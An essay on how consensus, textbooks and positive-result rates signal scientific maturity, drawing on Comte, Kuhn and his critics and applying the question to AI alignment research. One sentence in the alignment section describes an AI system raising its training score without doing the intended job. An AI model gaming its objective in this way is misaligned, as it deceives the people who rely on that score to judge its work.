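# Consensus, textbooks and agreement rates as signs of scientific maturity

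## What scientific maturity is, and the signs said to show it

A scientific field is mature when its members build on settled knowledge without re-arguing it. A chemist reporting a new compound can take the existence of atoms and the layout of the periodic table for granted, because she and her referees learned both as students. In an immature field, each author has to argue for basic assumptions first, and the next author may start from different ones. Maturity comes in degrees, and a field can be mature in one part and not in another. Physicists, for example, agree on how to calculate the spectrum of hydrogen but disagree about what dark matter is.

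Age is one of several other properties that often accompany maturity and that people mistake for it. Political thought is far older than modern chemistry, yet the French philosopher Auguste Comte, in *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte* (Harriet Martineau's condensed translation of lectures he published between 1830 and 1842), found writers on society still caught in "eternal disputes about divine right and the sovereignty of the people". Molecular biology, by contrast, matured quickly. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, and by 1966 biologists had the full table of the genetic code, which later biologists have taken as given.

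A field's size and output mislead in much the same way. In *Social Sciences as Sorcery*, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski (1973) mocked colleagues who mistook growth in their numbers for progress. He wrote that the number of professional social scientists was growing at a rate that would overtake the world's population within a few hundred years, while many of the "revolutions" they announced were trivial steps forward, or steps back. His book is a polemic, but publication counts raise the same difficulty. *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge* (Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk, 2022) cites a finding by the historian Derek de Solla Price from the early 1960s that the number of scientific journals doubled about every 13 years. The added journals could contain more settled knowledge or just more disputes.

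Prestige is also a poor guide to maturity. As Fanelli (2010) notes in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Comte thought sociology was the queen of the disciplines and the goal of all research, but also the least developed of them.

Truth is the property most easily confused with maturity, because settled knowledge sounds as though it must be true. Fanelli describes a case from evolutionary biology in which published estimates of the heritability of sexually selected traits, of which the peacock's tail is the usual example, were low for many years. Then new mathematical models predicted that heritability should be high, and the published estimates suddenly rose. The animals had presumably not changed, so at least one of the two sets of estimates was badly wrong, even though the results within each set agreed. Comte warned against a related confusion between precision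 and certainty. The statement that the angles of a triangle add up to three right angles is precise but false, while the statement that every man will die is certain but imprecise, because it doesn't specify when.

### The core and the research frontier

Scientists disagree even in the most mature fields. The sociologist Stephen Cole explained this in *Making Science* (1992) by distinguishing a field's core from its research frontier. The core consists of the contributions that have passed evaluation and that everyone accepts as true and important, while the frontier consists of all the work still under evaluation. Fanelli describes the core more practically, as the theories and concepts a researcher has to know in order to contribute at all, which are roughly the content of advanced university textbooks. Most frontier work never enters the core, because later work contradicts it or everyone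 forgets it.

Maturity, as defined above, depends on how much a field has in its core and how firmly its members hold it. The talks at a physics conference might be almost all argument, but they would reveal almost nothing about whether physics is mature, because people don't give conference talks about Maxwell's equations being right. Comparisons between fields therefore have to match core with core, or frontier with frontier. Comparing an old field's textbooks with a new field's latest preprints is an easy mistake to make, and it will always make the old field look more mature.

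Cole's core is hard to measure directly, so researchers measure something countable instead. Kedrick and colleagues used the language of abstracts from 582,679 articles in the physical sciences and about two million in the social sciences. They linked any two concepts that appeared in the same abstract and treated densely connected groups of central concepts as conceptual cores. A periphery of more specific terms surrounded each core. For example, they found concepts like "vaccination" in a core and concepts like "diastolic blood pressure" outside it. Turnover among core concepts fell by 16 to 32 percent in the physical sciences between 1966 and 2016 and by 18 to 33 percent in the social sciences between 1993 and 2016. The cores also shrank as a share of all concepts because new concepts accumulated in the periphery.

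This may mean that fields are settling down, but a concept can be central to such a network because everyone uses it, including people who dispute it. Economists who reject the idea that markets are efficient still write "market efficiency" in their abstracts. The cores hardened in sociology, psychology and economics as well as in physics, so a hardening vocabulary cannot by itself explain why observers think of physics as the more mature field.

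### Comte's hierarchy and the modern explanation

Comte's explanation of why some fields reach settled knowledge before others is still the starting point. He held that every branch of knowledge passes through three stages. In the theological stage people explain events by the will of supernatural beings, and in the metaphysical stage by abstract forces. In the positive stage they stop looking for ultimate causes and look for laws, meaning regular relations between phenomena. He wrote that a branch reaches the positive stage early in proportion to its "generality, simplicity, and independence of other ...".

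From this he derived an order: mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, physiology and, last, what he called social physics and later renamed sociology. He reasoned that the most general phenomena are also the simplest, because whatever holds in the most cases must be free of the peculiarities of any one case. Each later class of phenomena obeys the laws of the earlier classes and adds something of its own. A chemical reaction, for example, is subject to weight, heat and electricity, but also has something specifically chemical about it. A chemist therefore needs physics, while a physicist can manage without chemistry. Comte added a psychological reason, which was that people study the planets more calmly than they study their own governments.

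Comte did not claim that history had followed the order exactly. His scale puts astronomy before physics, but he admitted that nobody can give a full account of astronomy without optics, which is a branch of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*, his ranking has held up much better than the law of the three stages and is still the most popular classification of the sciences.

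The modern version, the hierarchy of the sciences, is the hypothesis that researchers find it harder to agree as one moves from the physical through the biological to the social sciences. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, explain this by the complexity of what each field studies. A system is more complex the more parts it has, the more those parts differ, the more they interact (especially when effects are out of proportion to causes), and the harder it is to separate from its surroundings. Physicists can isolate identical electrons in a vacuum chamber, but ecologists can't isolate a forest, and forests differ from one another. As complexity rises, practical and ethical limits force researchers to replace experiments with observation. They attempt fewer replications, and fewer of those succeed. They also spread their money and effort over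 many dissimilar cases, so the evidence needed to settle a dispute arrives late or not at all.

The hypothesis is compatible with some sciences maturing late and with some never maturing. Comte, who thought he was founding social science, expected it to reach the positive stage in its turn. Fanelli and Glänzel predict only that the ability to reach consensus declines along the scale, which would allow a lasting gap. They concede that complexity does not always rise along the scale, because simple behaviour sometimes emerges from complicated parts, and that nobody has an objective measure of complexity good enough to rank subfields.

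The hierarchy has two rivals. One is the view that a single break separates natural science from the study of human beings. The other is that the disciplines have no order and differ only because of their histories. The biological sciences matter most in choosing among these three views, since only the hierarchy puts them in the middle.

The complexity explanation makes it harder to judge a field by whether its members agree. They may disagree because their methods are bad, because the field has had too little time, or because the subject is very difficult, even with good methods and plenty of time.

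### Three signs, and what a sign has to do

People can't observe a field's maturity directly, so they rely on signs. Textbooks and shared methods are the most familiar. If a field has a core, someone can write it down and teach it, and students in different countries will learn the same things and solve the same problems. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave this idea its best-known form when he argued that a science matures by acquiring a paradigm, an accepted achievement that guides its research.

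Agreement is the second sign. Researchers in a mature field should give similar answers when asked to judge a claim, a method or the importance of a problem. They may agree about one of these without agreeing about the others.

The third sign is the positive-result rate, the share of papers testing a hypothesis that report full or partial support for it. A low rate is supposed to indicate a more mature field. Fanelli reasons that scientists tend to find what they expect, but that firm theory and methods leave them little room to choose a convenient hypothesis or analysis, so they have to accept whatever the experiment yields. Scientists in fields with looser theory and methods have more of this freedom and so find support for more of their hypotheses.

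Some of these signs are more closely tied to maturity than others. Agreement about basic claims is almost part of the definition of maturity, because a field whose members dispute everything has nothing settled to build on. Textbooks are less closely tied to it, since they are something a mature field tends to produce. The positive-result rate is the least closely tied, because its link to maturity depends on a theory about bias.

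A sign of maturity is useful only if it appears at different rates in mature and immature fields. The size of the difference determines how much can be learned from the sign, and its presence can be stronger or weaker evidence than its absence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90 percent of mature fields and 60 percent of immature fields have a standard textbook. Finding a textbook then favours maturity by 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Finding none favours immaturity by 40 to 10, or 4 to 1. If the figures were instead 50 percent and 5 percent, finding a textbook would favour maturity by 10 to 1, while finding none would favour immaturity by only 95 to 50, or slightly less than 2 to 1.

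The other requirement is that nothing else explains the difference, and many proposed signs have trouble meeting it. Fanelli and Glänzel count the number of authors on a paper as a sign of consensus, because a team forms around agreed aims and methods, but they note that big teams may instead form where there is more money. Frequent citation of books may come from tradition, and use of the first person may come from a journal's style guide. Earlier measures included how often lecturers pause in front of undergraduates and how old scientists are when they win the Nobel prize. A sceptic can attribute all of these to the customs of different disciplines. The positive-result rate also has a rival explanation, which supports the opposite conclusion, because a field with good theories should make predictions that are more often correct.

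### The argument about AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A typical problem is that a system trained to maximise a score may raise the score without doing the job the score was meant to measure. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. A small group at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, worked on the problem from the 2000s, mostly outside universities and mostly without experiments. As a branch of machine learning, the field dates from about 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of problems that others could study on real systems. In 2026 alignment is therefore roughly ten years old counting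 from the experiments, or twenty or more counting from the first people to work on it full time.

AI alignment has no obvious place on Comte's scale. Neural networks are convenient to study because researchers can copy them exactly, run them again from the same starting point and record every number inside them, which biologists cannot do with a mouse. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, benefits most from this. But alignment also concerns what people intend, and human intentions belong with the subjects Comte put last.

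Critics of the field, and quite a few people in it, make an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Mature sciences have textbooks, shared methods and agreement among their researchers.
2. AI alignment lacks textbooks, shared methods and agreement.
3. So AI alignment is immature.

The argument can fail in two places. One is its second line, the factual premise that alignment lacks these signs. We can only settle this by looking at the field, and the answer may well be mixed. For example, a field can have a standard course but no standard textbook, and its members can use the same methods every day while disagreeing completely about which problems matter.

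The argument is also weak where it infers immaturity from a missing sign. The inference is valid if every mature science has all three signs. If the first line means only that mature sciences usually have them, a missing sign is evidence of immaturity, and its strength depends on how often mature fields lack that sign and on what else might explain the gap. For example, nobody may have had time to write the textbook, or the core may exist only in code and scattered papers. Even a sound argument would leave open the more practical question of whether the field is a few years from settled knowledge or has stopped moving towards it, since "immature" describes both.

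## Kuhn's argument that a paradigm marks a mature science

The idea that a mature science has a paradigm comes from Thomas Kuhn, who took a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1949 and then turned to the history of science. By the late 1950s he had written a book on the Copernican revolution, but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, he still had no account of what scientists do between revolutions. He spent the academic year 1958–59 at a research centre in Stanford, California, where most of his colleagues were social scientists, and noticed how often they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate.

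In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) doubted that natural scientists had firmer or more permanent answers to questions about scientific method than social scientists did. Yet astronomers and chemists rarely argued about these questions, while psychologists and sociologists seemed to argue about them constantly. He concluded that natural scientists can do without a shared philosophy of method because they share concrete examples of successful research that everyone in the field accepts and imitates. He called these examples paradigms.

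### From competing schools to a shared achievement

Kuhn's first case, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is the study of light. From antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of the nature of light won general acceptance. Some writers thought light consisted of particles given off by bodies, others that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that it was an interaction between that medium and something coming out of the eye. Each school stressed the phenomena that its theory explained best, and either added ad hoc explanations for the rest or left them for later. Writers couldn't assume that their readers shared their starting point, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, using whichever experiments suited him. They spent as much effort arguing with the other schools as explaining light.

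Kuhn accepted that those who studied optics before Newton were scientists, and that Newton drew on their discoveries, but he thought the net result of their work was "something less than science". Newton's *Opticks* changed this, and during the eighteenth century nearly everyone in the field worked from his view that light consists of particles. Physicists later replaced that view with a wave theory, and then with a theory of photons. A paradigm therefore doesn't have to be true to end the quarrel between schools.

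The early schools also struggled to decide which facts to collect. Without a paradigm, every fact that might bear on a subject seems equally relevant, so investigators gather whatever is easy to find, including what doctors and metalworkers can tell them. Francis Bacon's natural history of heat listed heating by mixture, which later proved very revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated to explain. Such collections also left out important details. Almost none of the early writers on electricity mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. They had seen this electrical repulsion but thought it was a mechanical effect.

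According to Kuhn, in the first half of the eighteenth century there were nearly as many views of electricity as important experimenters, although most of them read each other's work. One group treated attraction, and the production of electricity by friction, as fundamental. It explained repulsion as a kind of rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. Another group treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but had difficulty explaining attraction and repulsion.

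The fluid theory covered the known facts no better than its rivals, but it gave people a reason to try bottling electricity. Several tried, and in the early 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would ever have made one. Benjamin Franklin then proposed that charging the jar adds fluid to the inside and drives an equal amount away from the outside, so the total stays the same. According to Kuhn, this explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for Franklin's theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Sometime between 1740 and 1780, electricians began to take the foundations of their field for granted.

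On Kuhn's account, an achievement like Franklin's becomes a paradigm if it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Open-endedness matters because a theory that solved everything would leave its followers with no research to do.

The new paradigm also changes the group. Most members of the older schools convert, and the profession ignores the rest. Franklin reported that Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect except for one pupil. Researchers stop writing books for any educated reader and start writing short articles for colleagues, because they can leave the foundations to textbooks. Kuhn adds that specialist journals and societies have usually appeared when a field received its first paradigm, but that in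 recent times they have gained prestige of their own. A modern field may well set them up without having a paradigm.

Electricians agreed on Franklin's achievement and on how to build on it, but they still disagreed about the nature of electricity. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids, and the profession remained divided over this for many years. But electricians soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the one-fluid and two-fluid theories, and both camps went on using Franklin's results.

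Kuhn's two worked examples may not be enough to support a general claim. Both come from physics, and he chose them knowing how they ended. He says the same pattern held for the study of heat before Joseph Black, chemistry before Boyle and Boerhaave, and geology before Hutton, but he mentions each only briefly. He exempts mathematics and astronomy, whose first paradigms are prehistoric, and fields like biochemistry, which formed from specialties that were already mature. He also admits in his preface that he left biology out, partly because he knew it less well.

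### Why research speeds up

Kuhn calls research under a paradigm normal science, and describes most of it as mopping up. A new paradigm is largely a promise, because it has solved a few problems well and suggests that many others can be solved the same way. Newton's work implied, for example, that the force between two unit masses at unit distance is the same everywhere, but Newton could solve his own problems without knowing its size. Nobody built an apparatus that could measure it until about a century after the *Principia*, and physicists have been improving on Henry Cavendish's measurement ever since. Few people would put that much work into measuring a number without a theory that gave them reason to think it existed and mattered.

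The same confidence allowed Charles Coulomb to find the law of electrical force. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other particle at a distance. He therefore built equipment to measure the force between charges small enough to count as points, and found that the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Several of his contemporaries had predicted this result.

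Part of the gain in speed comes from researchers not having to restate fundamentals. The rest comes from the kind of problem they work on, which Kuhn discusses in the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*. He uses "puzzle" to mean a problem that people can confidently assume has a solution. A random selection of pieces from two jigsaw boxes is not a puzzle, because it may be impossible to complete. Finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace may not be a puzzle either, however much people want them.

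A puzzle also comes with rules about what counts as solving it. A child who makes a pretty picture from jigsaw pieces has not solved the jigsaw unless every piece is used and the pieces interlock without being forced. In the eighteenth century, astronomers repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances, which would have been like trimming the pieces. Others kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it to the moon's motion. Astronomers could all tell that he had solved the problem because they had accepted the same rules.

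Kuhn says that normal science *seems* to move so fast partly because researchers choose problems that they ought to be able to solve if they are clever enough. They dismiss other problems, sometimes including socially important ones, as metaphysical, as someone else's business or as too much trouble. A field whose purpose is to solve one hard problem can't choose its problems so freely, so it may look slower than physics even if its researchers are just as good. Kuhn himself treats medicine, technology and law as different from the sciences in this respect, because they exist mainly to meet an outside need.

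### The revision of 1969

In July 1965 philosophers met in London to discuss Kuhn's book, and Karl Popper chaired the session. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) collected the papers in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, though some were written or finished only years later. One of the friendliest to Kuhn was Margaret Masterman's *The Nature of a Paradigm*. Masterman, who worked in computing at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, indexed Kuhn's book and found that he used "paradigm" in at least 21 senses, including a myth, a textbook, a set of political institutions and a factory for machine tools.

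She sorted these senses into three groups: a metaphysical outlook, a set of research habits that a community shares, and an artefact, meaning a tool or worked example that people use to solve puzzles. She thought the artefact was fundamental, because nobody can solve a puzzle with an outlook alone. She also noticed a circularity. If a paradigm is an achievement that the whole field already recognises, researchers in a new field can't know they are following one until it has succeeded. She answered that a new science starts from "some trick, or embryonic technique, or picture", together with the insight that it applies to the subject, and that the theory and the recognition come later.

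Kuhn responded in a 1969 postscript to the second edition of his book, where he distinguished two senses of "paradigm". The first is the disciplinary matrix, the whole set of commitments that a scientific community shares. It includes formulas such as Newton's second law, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as accuracy and simplicity. The second sense is the exemplar, a part of the matrix. Exemplars are solved problems on which researchers model new solutions, and Kuhn thought they were the most original and least understood part of his book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists use exemplars to find new puzzles and ways of solving them, and as the standard for judging proposed solutions.

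Kuhn's own illustration comes from mechanics. A student who has memorised the law f = ma still can't do much with it. For a body in free fall it becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²,

where m is the mass of the body, g the acceleration due to gravity and s the distance fallen in time t. For a simple pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt².

In harder cases the law takes forms that look even less like the original. The student has no general rule for writing down the right version in a new situation. She learns by working through problems until she can see a new one as similar to an old one. Kuhn argued that researchers learn in the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as like a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a real swinging body as a collection of Galileo's ideal pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing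 out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum.

The postscript also changed the argument about maturity. In the 1962 preface, Kuhn had already conceded that each of the early schools had "something much like a paradigm", and that having one was not quite enough to make a field mature. In 1969 he made it his official view that every scientific community has a paradigm, including each of the competing schools, and that a field matures when it gets a different kind of paradigm. The new kind identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solutions and gives researchers confidence that a clever enough person will solve them. "Pre-paradigm" is therefore misleading by Kuhn's own account, although people still use the term, including about AI alignment.

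Kuhn's 1969 revision makes his theory more plausible but makes a paradigm less useful as a sign of maturity. In the 1962 version, an observer could ask whether the members of a field accept a common achievement. The observer now also has to ask whether that achievement keeps producing puzzles that people then solve. That is harder to tell from outside the field, and the answer comes close to restating what maturity is.

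### Testing the premises

Kuhn never set out the argument as a list, but it needs something like the following:

1. While a field consists of competing schools, its researchers argue about foundations, and this prevents them from building up settled knowledge.
2. In a mature science, outside its occasional revolutions, researchers work within a single paradigm.
3. Research within a paradigm adds to knowledge in a way that debate about foundations does not.
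4. Puzzle-solving under a paradigm is what most clearly separates science from other activities.
5. So the acquisition of a paradigm that supports puzzle-solving marks the point at which a field becomes a mature science.

Masterman's paper questions how much competing schools prevent progress. She distinguished fields that have no paradigm from fields that have too many, and she put the psychology, social science and information science of the 1960s in the second group. In such a field, each technique defines its own subfield, where researchers solve puzzles and can become technically quite advanced. But each subfield is much narrower than the subject people originally wanted to understand, and the techniques imply conflicting definitions of that subject. Progress therefore stays within subfields, and the argument about fundamentals continues until somebody finds a deeper paradigm that covers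 several of them.

Kuhn's concession that the early schools have paradigms is compatible with all of this, but it means that disagreement across a whole field is weak evidence about the research within it. Someone who surveys only the disagreements between schools could mistake a field with several working paradigms for one with none.

Critics objected more directly to the claim that a mature science has a single paradigm. Popper thought it fitted astronomy fairly well but not the theory of matter, where at least three views had competed since antiquity: that matter is continuous, that it consists of atoms, and various attempts to combine the two. He thought the discussion between them had been constant and fruitful. Paul Feyerabend, who had been Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley, made a similar point about nineteenth-century physics, which included mechanics, a theory of heat that did not rely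 on mechanics, and the theory of electromagnetic fields. He argued that these theories were incompatible and that the conflicts between them helped to overthrow classical physics.

Kuhn replied in the postscript that until about 1920 no scientific community had the nature of matter as its special subject. Several communities used theories of matter as tools, and they could choose different theories. He also thought that a community has to agree only on what its work requires. For example, chemists in the early nineteenth century all relied on fixed combining weights, which John Dalton's atomic theory had made standard, but they still argued about whether atoms existed.

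The chemistry example is a good one, but the reply relies on communities that can be very small, perhaps a hundred people. A critic could complain that any field will show agreement if one cuts it into small enough pieces. Kuhn tried to block this objection by insisting that historians should first identify communities by who trained together, who attends the same conferences and who cites whom, and only then look for a paradigm. Following that order could show the claim to be false, but Kuhn had not followed it himself.

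Popper's best-known objection is to the value of normal science. He agreed that it exists, and thanked Kuhn for making him see it clearly. But he thought the normal scientist "has been badly taught", having learned to apply a technique without asking why it works, and he considered the spread of this attitude a danger to science and to civilisation. If Popper is right, a field could have a paradigm, solve puzzles steadily and have no disputes about foundations simply because its teachers have trained students not to ask why their techniques work.

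Kuhn answered that severe testing depends on normal science. Researchers who agree on what counts as solving a puzzle also agree on what counts as failing to solve it. At first they blame the person who failed, but when the best people in the field repeatedly fail at the same point, they start to suspect the theory. Those failures test the theory much more precisely than a debate between schools could. Schindler goes further in *Normal Science*, arguing that the charge of dogmatism misreads Kuhn. Scientists stick with a paradigm because it has worked and nobody has a better one, and Kuhn's book never calls normal scientists dogmatic or uncritical.

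That is a fair defence of the book, but Kuhn also wrote a paper called "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" in the same period, so it is easy to see where Popper got the idea. The two also disagreed less than they seemed to. Popper held that science needs some dogmatism, since people who abandon a theory at the first criticism never find out how strong it is. They still disagreed about how much commitment is healthy and how common it is in practice, and neither had good evidence of how common it is.

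Published papers alone probably make normal science look more common than it is. The historian L. Pearce Williams gave the example of Michael Faraday in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. Faraday's published papers of the 1830s make him look like a perfect puzzle-solver, with each experiment following from the one before, but his diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821.

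At the London meeting, Kuhn had used the example of astrology to defend his claim that puzzle-solving separates science from other activities. Astrologers made testable predictions and admitted that many of them failed, so Kuhn argued that Popper was wrong to exclude astrology for being untestable. But astrologers had no puzzles to solve. An astronomer whose prediction failed could check old observations, make new ones or adjust the geometry of the orbits. An astrologer could blame an uncertain hour of birth, poor tables or many other things, but he couldn't learn from any of them how to do better next time. Ptolemy and Kepler practised both subjects, but they had research problems only in astronomy.

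Feyerabend replied that professional criminals solve puzzles too, and that much of what Kuhn says about normal science remains true if one replaces "normal science" with "organised crime". The comparison holds up well. A safe-breaker learns from worked examples, knows that the safe can be opened, can tell at once whether he has succeeded, and spends no time on foundational questions. Together, the two examples suggest that puzzles are probably necessary for a mature science, but that they are not sufficient.

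In his reply to his critics in the 1970 volume, Kuhn requires more of a mature science than puzzles. The field must produce concrete predictions, and for some class of phenomena these must succeed consistently. Its techniques must rest on a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them. Those improvements must be hard enough to require real talent. The safe-breaker presumably fails the requirement to have a theory. These conditions make the argument much more convincing, but it no longer depends mainly on the paradigm. Nearly anyone would consider a field that met all of them mature, whatever they thought of Kuhn.

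### What Kuhn does not claim

Feyerabend had a practical reason to worry about the argument. Several social scientists had told him that Kuhn had finally taught them how to turn their field into a science, by restricting criticism, cutting the number of general theories to one and making students work within it. Kuhn replied that they had badly misunderstood him. He had no remedy to offer a field in the early stage and doubted that one existed. In a passage from the same reply, quoted by Schindler, he argued that scientists could not choose any theory they liked and then enforce it, because normal science is possible "only with very special boxes", and nature has to fit them. Nollet's school died out because Franklin could explain the Leyden jar. If the electricians of 1740 had just agreed to adopt one of their theories, they would have had consensus but little basis for further research.

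Kuhn thought that many fields become mature and that the transition is worth struggling for, but he did not claim that every field will make it, and he thought no prescription could force it. Philosophers have debated fundamentals since the Greeks, and he gave no sign that he expected them to stop. In 1962 he left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm. He thought it natural for people who confront the same phenomena at an early stage to describe and interpret them differently, and found it surprising that in the sciences these differences ever largely disappear.

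## What a textbook does and does not show about a field

Once researchers in a field accept a paradigm, they have to teach it to new students. Kuhn thought they did this mainly with textbooks. He wrote that growing reliance on textbooks "or their equivalent" had accompanied the first paradigm in every science. If he was right, a field with no textbooks or equivalent is probably not mature. Having textbooks is much weaker evidence that a field is mature, because many immature fields have them too, and so did some that died out.

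### How textbooks train scientists

Kuhn developed his view of textbooks partly in two talks he gave before *Structure* appeared. He gave "The Essential Tension" in Utah in 1959 and "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" at an Oxford symposium in July 1961, whose proceedings A. C. Crombie edited as *Scientific Change* (1963). The philosopher Kindi calls the Oxford title provocative, since people usually describe scientists as open-minded and uncommitted. The historian of science Nye, in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views*, quotes Kuhn's equally blunt description of scientific training as a "dogmatic initiation in a pre-established tradition".

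Students spend most of this initiation studying exemplars and solving exercises modelled on them. Nye explains that the worked examples show students which problems matter as well as how to solve them.

In the natural sciences, textbooks also replace the original works. Kuhn observed that science students relied on them until the third or fourth year of graduate study, when they began their own research. A physics student doesn't need to read Newton, Faraday or Einstein, because recent textbooks contain everything she needs from them in a shorter and more precise form. Students of music, painting and literature learn mainly from the works of earlier artists. Students of history, philosophy and the social sciences use textbooks but also read classics and current research, so they meet several incompatible answers to the same question and have to judge between them.

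A reading list may be more informative than a library catalogue. Teachers who assign only a textbook must trust its author to have summarised the field correctly. Those who also assign the papers it cites may trust the summary less, or may just want students to see how the arguments went.

Kuhn thought that scientific education was narrower and more rigid than any other, except perhaps education in orthodox theology. He also thought it worked extremely well. It frees researchers to write only for their colleagues, and Kuhn noted that a scientist who writes a book is more likely to harm his professional reputation than to improve it. Rigid training even helps the field notice when something has gone wrong. It prepares scientists badly for finding a new approach, but Kuhn didn't think this mattered much for the field as a whole, as long as somebody eventually found one, usually a young person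 or a newcomer.

Schindler argues that Kuhn did not think working scientists were dogmatic, and that the passages that seem to say so are about how students are educated. If he is right, textbooks show what a field requires its students to accept, but its researchers may hold the same beliefs more critically.

### What textbook authors leave out

Kuhn argued that textbooks rewritten after a scientific revolution conceal that it happened. Textbook writers want to teach students quickly what scientists now think they know, so they mention earlier scientists only where their work contributes to problems that are still in the book. Kuhn didn't accuse the writers of dishonesty, but students come away with the impression that scientists have always worked on today's problems, and that each generation added a few facts to what was already known.

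Chemistry textbooks often credit Robert Boyle with the definition of a chemical element. Boyle did write a definition close to the modern one, but he said it only paraphrased a traditional idea, and he offered it to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn thought the mistake itself was trivial, but he objected to the suggestion that one person can invent a concept like "element", which gets most of its meaning from the theories and laboratory procedures that surround it.

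Scientists also tidy up the history of their fields. John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he came to his atomic theory, and in all of them he appears to have been interested early on in the proportions in which chemicals combine. But he seems to have reached that problem late, together with its solution, after applying questions from physics and meteorology to chemistry. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes bodies fall through distances proportional to the square of the time. Galileo found the mathematical relation, but he rarely discussed forces.

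According to *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure* (2024), Comte distinguished two methods of teaching a science. The historical method follows the course of discovery, while the theoretical method presents the science as a system of rational conclusions. Science and engineering textbooks still use the theoretical method, and the chapter argues that this obscures the role of accident when the rules didn't determine which theory to choose. Kuhn and James Conant, the Harvard president who brought him into teaching, preferred to teach through historical case studies.

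Textbooks are a poor way to detect disagreement in a field. Physics textbooks have described light first as particles, then as waves, then as photons, but a student in any of these periods would have found a coherent subject and little sign of the earlier dispute. A textbook for a divided field can look just as coherent if its author presents one school's views and leaves out the others. An outsider who reads only that book can't tell whether the other schools have lost or the author has ignored them.

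Kuhn's account also has limits. The historian Wang links Kuhn's interest in textbooks partly to the reform of American science textbooks then under way, and reports that critics have mainly questioned how widely Kuhn's theory applies. Historians now pay more attention to how textbooks help construct knowledge, and to who wrote, published and bought them. Some of their work undermines Kuhn's assumption that textbooks only record a consensus researchers have already reached.

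### Four properties of a field's textbooks

When people say that a field "has a textbook", they could mean any of these:

- Somebody has written a textbook on the subject.
- Rival textbooks cover the same material.
- The material lasts from one edition, and one generation, to the next.
- The exercises have answers that all teachers of the subject accept.

The existence of a textbook shows very little about a field, because it requires only one willing author and a publisher who expects enough students to buy it. A large undergraduate course will have textbooks whether or not researchers agree, while an advanced specialty with 200 members may never have one.

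Rival books that cover the same material are more informative, because they suggest that several people, asked what a student must know, would give similar answers. In his Oxford talk, Kuhn observed that science textbooks competing for the same course differ mainly in level and teaching methods, and hardly at all in substance. But the writers must have chosen their material independently, and often they haven't. Publishers like books that resemble the market leader, and teachers dislike rewriting their lectures. Governments can also impose uniformity. French school chemistry books used a notation based on equivalent weights until about the 1890s, decades after most chemists abroad had changed to atomic weights. Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent and other historians of chemistry have traced this partly to the official syllabus.

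Material that stays in textbooks for a long time is evidence that a field has settled something. It is stronger evidence if new findings could have led authors to remove the material but didn't, because a passage can also survive when nobody checks it. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, has stayed in textbooks through several changes in what physicists think a gas is, even though each change gave them a reason to drop it. But we shouldn't expect everything in a mature science's textbooks to last, since on Kuhn's account even the best sciences rewrite theirs after a revolution.

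Exercises with agreed answers come closest to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar. If every teacher marks the same solution right, and students can use it as a model for problems nobody has set before, the field has a shared way of working. Having such exercises is therefore probably the most useful of the four properties, but it can mislead, because teachers will also agree on the answer to a question that only tests whether the student has memorised the book.

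Textbook authors may choose exercises partly because they are easy to mark. The historian of physics David Kaiser studied how American physicists taught quantum mechanics after the Second World War, when enrolments rose very quickly. He found that teachers and textbook authors spent less time on what the theory means and more on calculations, which suited large classes. Physicists had not settled the questions of interpretation, and they still haven't. The exercises in those books accurately reflect physicists' agreement on how to calculate, but a reader could easily mistake this for agreement about the theory as a whole.

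### Good textbooks of bad doctrines

Humoral medicine, which held that health depends on the balance of four fluids, or humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile), had an excellent textbook tradition. From the twelfth century, medical students in Europe learned the theory from the *Articella*, a collection of short texts that opened with an introduction to Galen's medicine by the ninth-century physician Hunayn ibn Ishaq. Advanced students read Avicenna's *Canon*, an early eleventh-century encyclopaedia that sets out the elements, temperaments, humours and organs in order, and then diseases and drugs. Professors at Padua still lectured on it in the seventeenth century.

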